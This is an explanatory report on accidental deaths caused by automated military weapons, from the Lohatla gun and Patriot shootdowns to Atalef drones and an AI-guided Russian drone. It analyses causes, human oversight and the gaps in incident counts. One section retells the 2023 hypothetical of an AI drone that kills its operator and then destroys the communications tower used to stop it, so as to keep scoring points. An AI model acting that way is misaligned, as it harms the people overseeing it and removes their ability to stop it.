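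After investigating those incidents, Yahalom, the army's specialist engineering unit, told soldiers not to approach or move a fallen Atalef and to call bomb disposal instead. Nobody called a bomb disposal team to the post on 24 September. Kali and Moalem were certified and experienced operators, but it is not public whether they knew of the instruction. They also had a reason to act, because a live charge was near their comrades.

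Unexploded Atalef drones could endanger civilians too. Ynet reported that one turned up in July 2026 in a field near Nahal Oz, an Israeli kibbutz close to Gaza, apparently with its explosive charge still attached. The army took an hour to confirm to residents that the drone was its own.

The army grounded its attack drones for 48 hours after the deaths. Ynet reported that the army extended the ban by a week on 27 September and called the extension a precaution. A team of experts led by a brigadier general was to find out what had happened.

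### The gun at Lohatla

An anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers on 12 October 2007 at the army's training centre at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The gun was an Oerlikon GDF-005, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre model known in South Africa as the Mark V. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) pointed out that it can target and fire at aircraft automatically and reload by itself. People therefore sometimes cite the accident as a case of a robot attacking its crew.

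The crews had set their eight guns to manual on the day of the accident, according to *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), a statement by the defence minister. This meant aiming each gun and then clamping it in position. In the other setting, which the minister called electric, the guns could move within boundaries stored in a computer. The guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, to fire at ground targets up to two kilometres away. It was the battery's first day with live ammunition, but another battery had fired 500 to 800 rounds from each of the eight guns two days earlier without an accident.

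The gun at the right-hand end of the row stopped firing. Technicians repaired it while the other guns kept firing, which was normal practice. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung left until it pointed along the row, and one barrel fired a burst into the neighbouring crews. The minister counted 15 injured, while some press reports said 14.

The first newspaper accounts described far more firing than the minister did. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) reported that the gun turned through a full circle and fired hundreds of shells while an officer tried to shut it down but could not because a "computer gremlin had taken over". The minister's figure was 15 to 20 shells. A short burst could still cause so many casualties because the guns stood in a row, so every other crew was in the line of fire once the gun had turned about 90 degrees.

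The official timing is doubtful, though. The minister first said the burst lasted under a second, and Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) quoted the minister telling parliament that it lasted one-eighth of a second. At about 550 rounds a minute, the rate in the first press account, a barrel fires roughly nine rounds a second, so it would need about two seconds to fire 15 to 20 rounds and could fire only one or two in an eighth of a second. Another report gave a duration of two seconds but only eight shells. Either the number of shells or the official duration must be wrong.

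Richard Young, an electronics engineer who ran a defence company, suspected the software. He told ITWeb, a South African technology news site, that his company had worked on upgrades to the army's air defence guns in the mid-1990s. He said he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials. The testers put up two steel poles with a rope between them to stop it swinging, but the gun eventually knocked the poles down. Young had also heard that Oerlikon had warned against fully automatic control of this model. Oerlikon took no part in the upgrade because South Africa was under an arms embargo at the time.

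The army's board of inquiry reached a different conclusion. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that the board found a broken connection between the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun from side to side, and the lever for selecting hand or motor drive. A technical committee led by independent engineers and scientists found that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country. The minister said that the manufacturer had not told South Africa about that failure or explained how to correct it. When the army inspected its 48 guns, it found sheared pins in ten.

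*Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the police also attributed the accident to a mechanical fault, and that both investigations ruled out software and human negligence. The sheared pins strongly support the mechanical explanation because they show that the same part was failing on other guns. Young's account of the trials shows that an automated gun could run away, but not that this one did so while its crew was using it in manual mode.

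The board's announced findings do not explain what force turned the gun or why the clamp did not hold it. Recoil may have turned it. The two barrels sit on either side of the centre, so firing only one twists the gun to that side. If the broken connection left the gun free to turn, recoil from the left barrel could have swung it left without any command from a computer. The board did not announce this explanation, which is inferred from the gun's layout.

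Young also thought, from the available information, that the crews had not fitted end-stops, physical blocks that prevent a gun from turning outside a set arc, and considered this negligent. End-stops strong enough to withstand the force would have protected the neighbouring crews whether the cause was a broken pin or a software error. The board found no negligence, but that finding is hard to assess without knowing whether the board considered end-stops. The full report was still not public when a later defence minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, confirmed that it was complete, according to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*.

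The board recommended redesigning the guns for safer handling and retesting them before the army accepted them back. Army Technology, a trade publication, later called the fault a design flaw. By the board's account, the gun malfunctioned in the narrow sense that a part broke, and no program aimed it at the crews.

### Propellers and drone boats

Uncrewed vehicles can injure people even when unarmed. The V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone made by the American company Shield AI, takes off and lands upright on its tail, so its propeller is close to anyone who handles it on the ground. CFO Dive reported that during a US Navy demonstration in April 2024, a sailor approached one as it was landing and caught a hand in the propeller, which partly amputated three fingers.

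Shield AI then added new landing gear and warning stickers near the propeller. It also changed the drone so that nobody had to help it launch or land, according to DroneXL (2026). The last change should have been the most useful because it let people stay away from the drone, whereas a sticker works only if people read and obey it. Fortune (2025) reported that the accident hurt the company's revenue that year.

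In another such accident on 12 May 2026, a V-BAT's propeller severed two fingers of a Romanian Navy official and fractured a third during a training exercise on a boat off the Texas coast, according to Reuters' *Drone crashes and severed fingers* (2026). Shield AI said the product was not defective and blamed a violation of safety procedures, but did not specify which procedure. Romania's defence ministry said it was too early to assign fault. Without knowing why the official's hand was near the propeller, outsiders cannot tell whether the work still required people to stand close despite the new design, or whether someone did so unnecessarily.

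Reuters also reported, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that crashes in testing or training destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BAT drones in the company's own fleet over 18 months. One crash started a grass fire that burned more than 40 acres in Texas. In a test of its ability to detect and avoid other aircraft, a V-BAT failed to detect a small plane carrying two employees and one employee's young son, and the plane had to turn away.

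Shield AI replied that it had a strong safety record and that mishaps were common for this kind of drone. It said that customers had reported only 10 since early 2025 and that the V-BAT had flown 18,000 hours since 2019. If those hours include the company's test flights, 50 crashes would mean at least one for every 360 hours, since any earlier crashes or customers' crashes would add to the total. Test flights are riskier than ordinary ones because engineers are trying out new software and equipment, so customers may well have had a better record. A former product manager, Jacob Miller, alleges that the company falsified or removed data in its mishap reports. Shield AI says his claims lack merit.

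Drone boats have also malfunctioned. During a US Navy test in mid-2025, a support boat was towing an autonomous vessel built by BlackSea Technologies when the vessel suddenly accelerated. It capsized the support boat and threw the captain into the water, Reuters reported in August 2025. Rescuers pulled out the captain, who declined medical attention. A few weeks later, off California, a software glitch caused a drone boat to stall. While officials were trying to fix it, another drone boat ran into its side, jumped over the deck and landed back in the water.

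A person with direct knowledge of both accidents blamed software failures and human error, including communication failures between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. Splitting control this way is dangerous during a tow because the crew may think the boat is inactive while one of the programs can still start its engine. It is not public whether that happened here, but a switch that physically disconnects the engine would protect the crew from either program.

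Both boats in the collision were empty. The same failure beside a crewed vessel, or with explosives on board, could have killed people.

### The simulated drone that "killed" its operator

The best-known story about a drone killing its operator is fictional. According to the Royal Aeronautical Society, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, told the society's conference in London in May 2023 about a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites. The operator sometimes refused permission to attack, which lost the drone points, so it killed the operator. After its trainers penalised it for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to stop its attacks.

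Many news outlets reported this as a real test, but the Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment from outside the military.

The reasoning in the story is still sound. Suppose a program earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys, and the operator forbids three attacks out of ten. The program earns 70 points if it obeys and 100 if it disables the operator, so one that learned only to maximise points would favour disabling the operator if it could find a way. Hamilton maintained that this outcome was plausible. But a real drone could behave this way only if its designers had set such careless rewards and left it able to attack its own side. There is no public evidence that any crew member has died like this.

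## Why do operators and organisations fail to stop these accidents?

In most of these accidents, someone could have prevented the deaths. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have waited a little longer, and the Taiwanese petty officer could have left the launch keys alone. Researchers have offered four main explanations for why people don't step in. The American sociologist Charles Perrow blamed the structure of the technology. Others blame weak organisations, and Jeffrey Ding blames the way armed forces buy software. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, blame the job of watching an automatic system.

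### Complex systems with no slack

Perrow set out normal accident theory in the 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, arguing that small faults will sooner or later combine into a serious accident in any system that is both complex and tightly coupled, however hard people try to prevent it. Complexity means that parts affect one another in ways the operators cannot foresee, and tight coupling means that each failure sets off the next before anyone has time to react. Such accidents are "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

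*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) retells Perrow's main example, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, in which ordinary faults combined in a way nobody had foreseen. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A pressure valve then opened and stuck, and its light failed. All of this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the stuck one.

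The Patriot shootdown of the American F/A-18 in 2003 fits the theory well. A false missile track combined with a misunderstood order, and a safeguard also contributed to the accident, because commanders had introduced the launchers' standby setting after the loss of the Tornado. The Tornado accident fits the theory less well. Tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, so preventing that accident mainly required fixing a known fault.

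Rare errors also add up over many encounters. Scharre notes that a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking each friendly aircraft it meets would make about 100 such attacks in a million encounters, even though that error rate sounds safe. This supports Perrow's claim that some accidents will happen "sooner or later". However, the claim gives no time limit, so no safety record, however long, could disprove it. The number of accidents also depends heavily on the error rate. If the rate were 1 in 10 million, the chance of even one attack in a million encounters would be only about 10%.

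### Organisations that rarely fail

High-reliability theory comes from studies of organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. These organisations train heavily, keep backups, study near misses and defer to whoever knows most about a problem. They also change who is in charge as the situation requires, in response to a dilemma that Perrow considered unavoidable. According to *Machine Failing*, Perrow's theory holds that tight coupling requires central control, because small faults spread quickly, while complexity requires decisions by people on the spot who understand the system.

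The strongest military evidence comes from SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which sets strict standards for design, materials, construction and testing. The Navy created it after losing the submarine *Thresher* in 1963. Scharre quotes a rear admiral who told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. It had since lost only one, the *Scorpion*, which SUBSAFE had not certified. At the old rate, it would have lost about 13. The programme very likely accounts for much of the improvement, although submarines would probably have become safer anyway, since the earlier figure includes some primitive boats.

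Scharre doubts that armed forces could apply such standards to every autonomous weapon in every country. Soviet and Russian submarines, for example, have had far more accidents. Weapons in combat also face an enemy trying to make them fail, which submarines on peacetime patrol do not.

The accidental missile launch in Taiwan in 2016 supports high-reliability theory, because better training and supervision would probably have stopped the crew from breaking the safety rules.

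The deaths in Gaza in September 2026 are a harder test of the theory, because the Israeli army had taken the recommended steps of studying earlier explosions of the same drone and issuing a warning. Either the warning never reached the two reservists, which means the army failed to pass on what it had learned, or it reached them and was not enough to prevent the deaths.

High-reliability researchers also value experienced operators who can work around procedures when necessary. *Machine Failing* describes a case in which this backfired. The captain of the American destroyer *John S. McCain* could not understand some of its navigation system's automated functions and got used to running the system in backup mode, which removed some safeguards. In August 2017 the crew became confused about which station was controlling the ship. The ship turned suddenly and hit a tanker near Singapore, killing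 ten sailors.

### Software built without its users

Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) traces these accidents back to how the software was developed, years earlier. American military software projects have usually followed a "waterfall" model, in which the contractor writes down the requirements, then designs, builds, tests and delivers the program. Soldiers mostly try it near the end, when large changes are expensive. But a study of military aviation accidents that Ding cites found that developers make 70 to 90% of safety-related decisions at the earliest stage.

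Ding argues that this causes accidents in three ways. Controls are confusing because users did not try them early enough. Developers do not learn how soldiers will really use the system. When users report a fault, it may be too late or too expensive to fix. Hawley recalled that one early set of Patriot controls was so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded the controls anyway because it had already spent the money.

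The Aegis system on the *Vincennes* had a similar history. Matt Jaffe, the engineer who wanted a rate-of-change indicator on its display, recalled that after the contractor sent the Navy a requirements document, the two met only once, for a few hours. The later trials were not very realistic, because crews could work out roughly where and when the test threats would appear. This prepared them poorly to identify an unexpected airliner.

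The 2001 battery change near Kandahar may be another example of this gap between makers and users. If the receiver's designers had watched controllers direct air strikes, they might have foreseen the mistake. But nothing public shows how the designers worked or whether they consulted controllers.

Ding contrasts this with Kessel Run, a US Air Force software unit that develops programs in short cycles with constant feedback from users. Its planning tool helped to schedule the evacuation of more than 120,000 people from Kabul in August 2021. When the number of flights overwhelmed the tool, engineers and users fixed it within 12 hours. This is encouraging, but it was a single mission, and the tool did not control weapons. Frequent changes to a weapon's software also carry risks, as the incomplete correction to Patriot's clock showed.

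All of Ding's cases are American. It is also easy, after an accident, to find a design decision that would have prevented it. Ding's argument is most convincing when users or testers had reported the fault beforehand, as they had with Patriot's tendency to misclassify aircraft.

### Watching a machine that is nearly always right

In 2004, after the Patriot accidents, Major General Michael Vane asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who quotes the question, thinks people are very bad at this kind of work. Crews have to stay attentive for hours while almost nothing happens, keep track of everything in the surrounding airspace, and then decide within seconds whether the computer is wrong.

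A machine's errors can be harder for operators to catch when it is more reliable. Suppose a system gives ten alerts a day and is right 999 times out of 1,000, so that it gives a false alert about once every 100 days. An operator who checks every alert carefully will usually find nothing wrong for months, and in that time will get the same results as a colleague who approves every alert immediately. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

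Automation can also leave people out of practice when they have to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The plane was flying normally, but the pilots misread what it was doing and stalled it, killing all 228 people on board. Scharre attributes the confusion partly to poor displays and automated functions that the pilots could not follow.

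The Tornado accident fits this explanation, since the crew accepted a wrong classification. The Army has since taught crews that the computer can be wrong and how to query its classifications, though Hawley wrote in 2017 that the training was still too short. The explanation says little about the launch in Taiwan, where nobody was relying on a computer's classification.

People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the *Vincennes* as an example and write that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner. This seems overstated, because Aegis correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but that did not identify it as an airliner. The crew may also have misread the display rather than distrusted it.

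### What the experiments show

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for automation bias. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most of these rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, which was wrong about half the time, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

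Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the modelled rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this pattern as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

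But these figures do not show how often the AI misled people, because they include everyone who switched from a wrong answer to a right one. The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5. They had good reason to take advice, so much of the switching may have been sensible.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with an AI adviser and the public in 9.0%, including rounds in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the figures were 8.3% and 18.2%.

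The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the public. It is sensible for officers to give more weight to a better-tested system. The researchers suggest that military training and education about AI may explain the results, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public. The analysis adjusted for this, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

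Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45% of rounds in both groups. This figure is misleading because it counts every round in which the AI was right and the person kept their original answer, apparently including rounds in which that answer was already correct.

Another recent experiment found no automation bias. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in which participants decided whether to approve air strikes. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a computer system, especially if many civilians were at risk. More detailed information removed the difference. The essay does not give the number of participants or say whether they were soldiers, so it is hard to judge how strong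 this evidence is.

Whether a study finds automation bias seems to depend a great deal on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that found none.

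These results are good evidence against the idea that officers will approve whatever a computer proposes, but weaker evidence about how a Patriot crew would behave. The cadets typically spent about 12 minutes on the whole survey, in no danger and with an adviser they had never used before. Hawley is concerned about people who have worked beside the same machine for months and almost never seen it make a mistake. The survey also could not test whether people miss a threat because the machine gives no alert.

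### One error, many times

Scharre argues that autonomous weapons carry a further risk because they can repeat a mistake. A crew that has to approve each attack can stop after the first one goes wrong. A weapon that nobody can stop may keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and so may every other weapon with the same software.

Suppose an army has 100 autonomous weapons, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day, so that an average of one fails per day. If the failures are independent, there is practically no chance that all 100 will fail on the same day. If a single flaw in their shared software causes every failure, the average is still one per day, but on any given day there is a 99% chance that none will fail and a 1% chance that all 100 will.

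Scharre thinks people are safer in this respect because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. This is true of slips such as typing the wrong digit, but less true of mistakes that come from training. Patriot crews had learned to trust the same system and saw the same classifications, so a different crew might well have fired at the Tornado too. Even so, people stopped and changed their procedures after the first accident, which a fully autonomous battery could not have done.

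The main reply is that commanders can limit how long a weapon operates, how large an area it searches and how much ammunition it carries. Scharre's own comparison of two radar-hunting weapons shows how much this matters. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. With the same fault in its seeker, the Harpy is more likely to come across a wrong target, but it can still hit only one. A reusable drone with several missiles could hit more. The upper limit is

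wrong attacks ≤ number of weapons × the smaller of (shots carried) and (shots per minute × minutes until someone stops it)

Twenty Harpies could therefore make at most 20 wrong attacks, while 20 drones with four missiles each could make 80 if nobody stopped them.

This reply largely answers the fear of an endless rampage, at least for small numbers of simple weapons. But limiting the number of attacks doesn't limit how many people each one kills, and a single S-200 missile killed 78 people on the Siberia Airlines flight. A time limit also makes a loitering weapon less useful, so commanders will want to relax the limit.

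### When does human approval help?

On 17 April 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American F-15E crew launched a guided weapon at a suspected radar site in Serbia. An officer in the aircraft steered it using the picture from its camera. Scharre recounts that the picture became clearer 12 seconds before impact and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and no identifiable radar.

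The officer could prevent the accident because the camera showed something the planners had not known and there was still time to change course. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had a similar advantage in September 1983, when a computer showed five American nuclear missiles on their way. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more, and he correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

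The crew that shot down the Tornado had no such independent information, because everything they knew about the target came through their own battery's equipment. They could have refused to fire but had little basis for doing so. Asking a second person to approve the launch from the same screen would probably not have helped much.

Scharre's preferred model is C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases. It automatically marks off areas around friendly aircraft where it must not fire, and a person then confirms each target. Scharre compares this person to a circuit breaker that stops one failure from leading to the next. He quotes an operator who described the job as a final check, but also said that the operator "just presses the button". Judging whether the check works would require knowing how often operators refuse to fire and whether they are right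 to, but C-RAM's refusal rate does not appear to be public.

Approval can also become a formality when there are too many targets to review. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. An officer who reviewed all 50 in a ten-hour day would have 12 minutes for each. War on the Rocks (2026) adds that software may remove some options before a commander sees them. On this view, the most important factor is whether the organisation treats judgement as a duty or as something that slows it down.

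Commanders may also have personal reasons to agree with the machine. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* points out that a commander who relies on intuition and is wrong may look negligent, while one who followed an AI recommendation can claim to have used the best tool available. This incentive may influence commanders more than automation bias does, and an anonymous survey would not detect it because respondents' careers don't depend on their answers.

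Official rules do little to clarify what human control requires. American air defences have long had to remain under "positive human control", but Hawley writes that nobody has clearly defined this, and that in practice it can mean little more than having someone at the console. Hepworth and colleagues note that the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This wording sensibly allows for different situations, but it does not specify how much time or information a person needs.

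The main disagreement is over whether training can get operators to check what the system proposes instead of just approving it. Kahn and colleagues' results suggest it can, at least for recognising aircraft in pictures. Hawley is no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean for a person supervising a nearly autonomous weapon.

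## How many people have died, and are automated weapons safer than the alternatives?

Nobody publishes an official total of accidental deaths from automated weapons. The 15 events in the table killed about 770 people, but the table includes only cases that reporters or investigators documented, so the real total must be higher. The main causes are the five from the first section: something broke, the specification was wrong, the input was wrong, the operator misunderstood the machine, or an enemy interfered. The table's last column rates the evidence for the cause, which is often weaker than the evidence for the deaths.

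| Date | Weapon and victims | Deaths | Main cause | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July 1988 | Aegis cruiser; Iran Air 655 | 290 | Operator misunderstood | Strong for the misreading, disputed for the display's part in it |
| 7 May 1999 | JDAMs; Chinese embassy, Belgrade | 3 | Wrong input | Moderate; China rejects the American account |
| 4 October 2001 | S-200; Siberia Airlines 1812 | 78 | Wrong specification | Moderate; strong only that the missile hit |
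| 13 October 2001 | JDAM; Kabul | 4 | Wrong input | Moderate; toll unconfirmed |
| 5 December 2001 | JDAM; troops near Kandahar | At least 26 | Wrong input | Moderate; unnamed officials |
| 23 March 2003 | Patriot; RAF Tornado | 2 | Wrong specification | Strong; board of inquiry |
| 2 April 2003 | Patriot; US Navy F/A-18 | 1 | Operator misunderstood | Moderate; two accounts differ |
| 12 October 2007 | Anti-aircraft gun; crews at Lohatla | 9 | Part broke | Fairly strong; same fault in ten guns |
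| 1 July 2016 | Hsiung Feng III; fishing boat | 1 | Operator misunderstood | Strong; official inquiry |
| 8 January 2020 | Tor-M1; Ukraine International 752 | 176 | Wrong input | Weak to moderate; Iran held the evidence |
| 10 May 2020 | Noor; support ship *Konarak* | 19 | Wrong specification | Weak; no published investigation |
| 28 February 2026 | Tomahawks; school in Minab | About 156 | Wrong input | Moderate; anonymous officials |
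| 16 May 2026 | Russian glide bomb; Dubovoye | 1 | Unknown | Weak |
| 6 July 2026 | Russian AI-guided drone; Zaporizhzhia | 3 | Unknown; may not be an accident | Weak to moderate; Ukrainian investigators |
| 24 September 2026 | Atalef drone; its crew in Gaza | 2 | Probably a failed safety mechanism | Moderate; preliminary inquiry |

The table leaves out the Scud strike at Dhahran and the attack on the *Atlantic Conveyor* because both were deliberate, the latter by Argentine pilots trying to sink British ships. No event in the table has enemy interference as its main cause, but this may only be because jamming is hard to detect afterwards.

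### A narrow count and a wider one

A narrow count includes only deaths in which the weapon did not work as designed. The broken gun at Lohatla killed nine people. The two men killed in Gaza probably belong in this count too, because their drone exploded after they had taken a step that should have prevented it, and including them would bring the total to 11.

American officials said that the S-200 had failed to destroy itself after overshooting its target. If that was a fault, rather than the missile finding a new target and carrying on as designed, the narrow count rises from 11 deaths to 89. A faulty homing device on the Noor, which one website suggested without apparent evidence, would add another 19.

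A wider count, which includes deaths in cases where people gave the machine wrong input or were misled by its output, comes to about 670. The two airliners shot down in 1988 and 2020 and the school in Minab account for 622 of those deaths, and all other incidents account for 48. In those three cases, the equipment seems to have processed its data correctly, and people either misread the result or had supplied bad information. The claim that automated weapons have accidentally killed hundreds of people therefore depends mostly on three cases of human error.

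The wider count still omits the 97 people who died on the Siberia Airlines flight and the *Konarak*. Most likely, nobody was misled about those targets, and the missiles' seekers locked on to objects that no one had selected. People usually fear this kind of failure from autonomous weapons, but both were ordinary radar-guided missiles.

### Deaths tied to machine learning

Only one event in the table involves a weapon that reportedly used learned software to choose its target. On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing a 19-year-old student and two men, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation. Ukrainian investigators believe operators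 programmed the drone to fly to the station and let its software pick the final target, probably the propane tanks it had been trained to recognise.

The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none was transmitting. This is good evidence that nobody was steering them, but a drone flying to preset coordinates would not need an antenna either. The evidence that software chose the target comes mainly from code that Ukrainian officials read from an unencrypted minicomputer. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article.

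Even if the Ukrainian account is right, the recognition software may have worked correctly. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station. That would be a flying error, made after the software had identified its target. It is also doubtful that the deaths were accidental. Whoever launched the drones was trying to blow up a petrol station in a city, and a hit on the propane tanks could easily have killed people too.

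No accidental death has yet been firmly attributed to a learned recogniser's mistake. The count rises to three if Zaporizhzhia is included, and to about 159 if Minab is also included because of the disputed claims about the Maven software. In 2024, a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes these as probably the first killings by autonomous drones. They should not be included in the total because the Ukrainians who launched the swarm meant to kill the soldiers in that area, even though no person had picked them out individually.

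A low count is only slightly reassuring, because armies have used this technology widely for only a short time. The Hindustan Times article reports that Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that its successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January. The ministry gave no comparable figure for strikes on the wrong target.

### Why there is no official total

Secrecy hides some deaths. The Pentagon has not published its findings on Minab. Euromaidan Press' *Crew fatigue, poor training, dead Russians* (2026) cites a report by the independent Russian outlet Astra that Russian authorities routinely conceal it when their aircraft accidentally bomb Russian territory. When such a bomb kills civilians, officials blame Ukraine, so the accident is recorded as an enemy attack.

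A derailment in Russia's Belgorod region shows how officials can delete information about an incident. The regional governor first wrote that an explosion might have damaged the track, then removed that statement from the post, according to Militarnyi's *Russians Dropped Bomb on Their Own Railroad in Belgorod Region* (2026). Bomb disposal workers took away a Russian FAB-500 bomb.

Military units can misclassify soldiers' deaths without any cover-up. If a drone kills a soldier under fire, the unit may record a combat death because nobody has time to work out whose drone it was. The explosion also usually destroys the drone's computer. Investigators could examine the technology used at Zaporizhzhia largely because some of the drones failed to explode.

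Deaths of civilians and local allies are especially likely to go uncounted. After the bombing near Kandahar, the first reported Afghan death toll was less than a quarter of later ones, even though American troops were at the scene. An accident in a village that no investigator visits may never be counted.

### What the incident databases count

Public databases fill some of the gaps, but they contain basic errors. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 444*, on the Tornado, lists the US Air Force as the Patriot's operator. *Incident 445*, on the F/A-18, lists the US Navy, probably because the dead pilot served in it. The US Army operated the Patriots in both cases. Each entry's automatic classification also presents AI as the main cause, although the RAF board found eight contributory factors in the Tornado's loss, and Patriot followed hand-written rules.

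The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that relies on language models. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and the models label each group an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, and a hazard is one that could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD does not independently check the reports.

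This definition covers far more than accidents, because a weapon that kills its intended target also leads to harm. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), for example, records the killings near Bakhmut. OECD's *AI-Enabled Drones Cause Widespread Harm in Ukraine Conflict* (2024) treats several general articles about drone warfare as one incident. It also describes Russia's Shahed 136 as AI-powered, though the basic model flies to coordinates that people set before launch.

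Voting by article can produce odd results too. The OECD's *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapon Tested by U.S. Military* concerns an automatic machine gun for shooting down drones. The models labelled one of the three articles as a hazard because the gun had hurt nobody. They labelled the other two as incidents, partly because the gun had jammed, so the event was classed as an incident.

The monitor can also count the same deaths twice. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event. The Zaporizhzhia deaths appear in OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) and again two weeks later in OECD's *UN Raises Alarm Over AI-Powered Lethal Drones Causing Civilian Deaths in Ukraine* (2026), after a United Nations official commented on them. Adding up the two entries gives six deaths instead of three. The first entry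 also describes the drone as hitting the petrol station, but the drone missed it.

The OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* reports that incidents recorded by the monitor were increasing but made up a stable share of all the AI news events it detected. The increase therefore doesn't prove that AI is becoming more dangerous. The monitor is useful for finding cases to investigate, but its totals are a poor measure of accidental deaths.

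### The few rates that exist

The Associated Press reported that by early December 2001, American forces had used about 3,500 JDAMs in Afghanistan and had three known accidents. That is about one accident per 1,170 JDAMs. With only three accidents, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 5,600, allowing for chance alone.

The figure also includes only accidents that became public. Up to 5% of the bombs failed in the original tests. If 2% failed in Afghanistan, that would be 70 bombs. Most may have landed where they hurt nobody, but some may have hurt people without anyone reporting it.

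The numbers for Russia's glide bombs are larger. Kyiv Post (2026) published a British intelligence assessment that includes Astra's count of bombs that fell by accident on Russian territory or occupied parts of Ukraine. *In eleven months, russia has dropped nearly 44,000 guided aerial bombs* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2025) reports that Russia launched nearly 40,000 in 2024 and nearly 44,000 in the first 11 months of 2025, a pace of about 48,000 a year. *Analysts record huge rise in Russian glide bomb, missile and drone strikes* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025) cites a Ukrainian government initiative that counted more than 60,000 in 2025. The 2026 launch figure below uses the British estimate of 180 to 250 a day.

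| Period | Accidental drops | Bombs launched | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 165 | 40,000 | 1 in 240 |
| 2025 | 143 | 48,000–60,000 | 1 in 340 to 1 in 420 |
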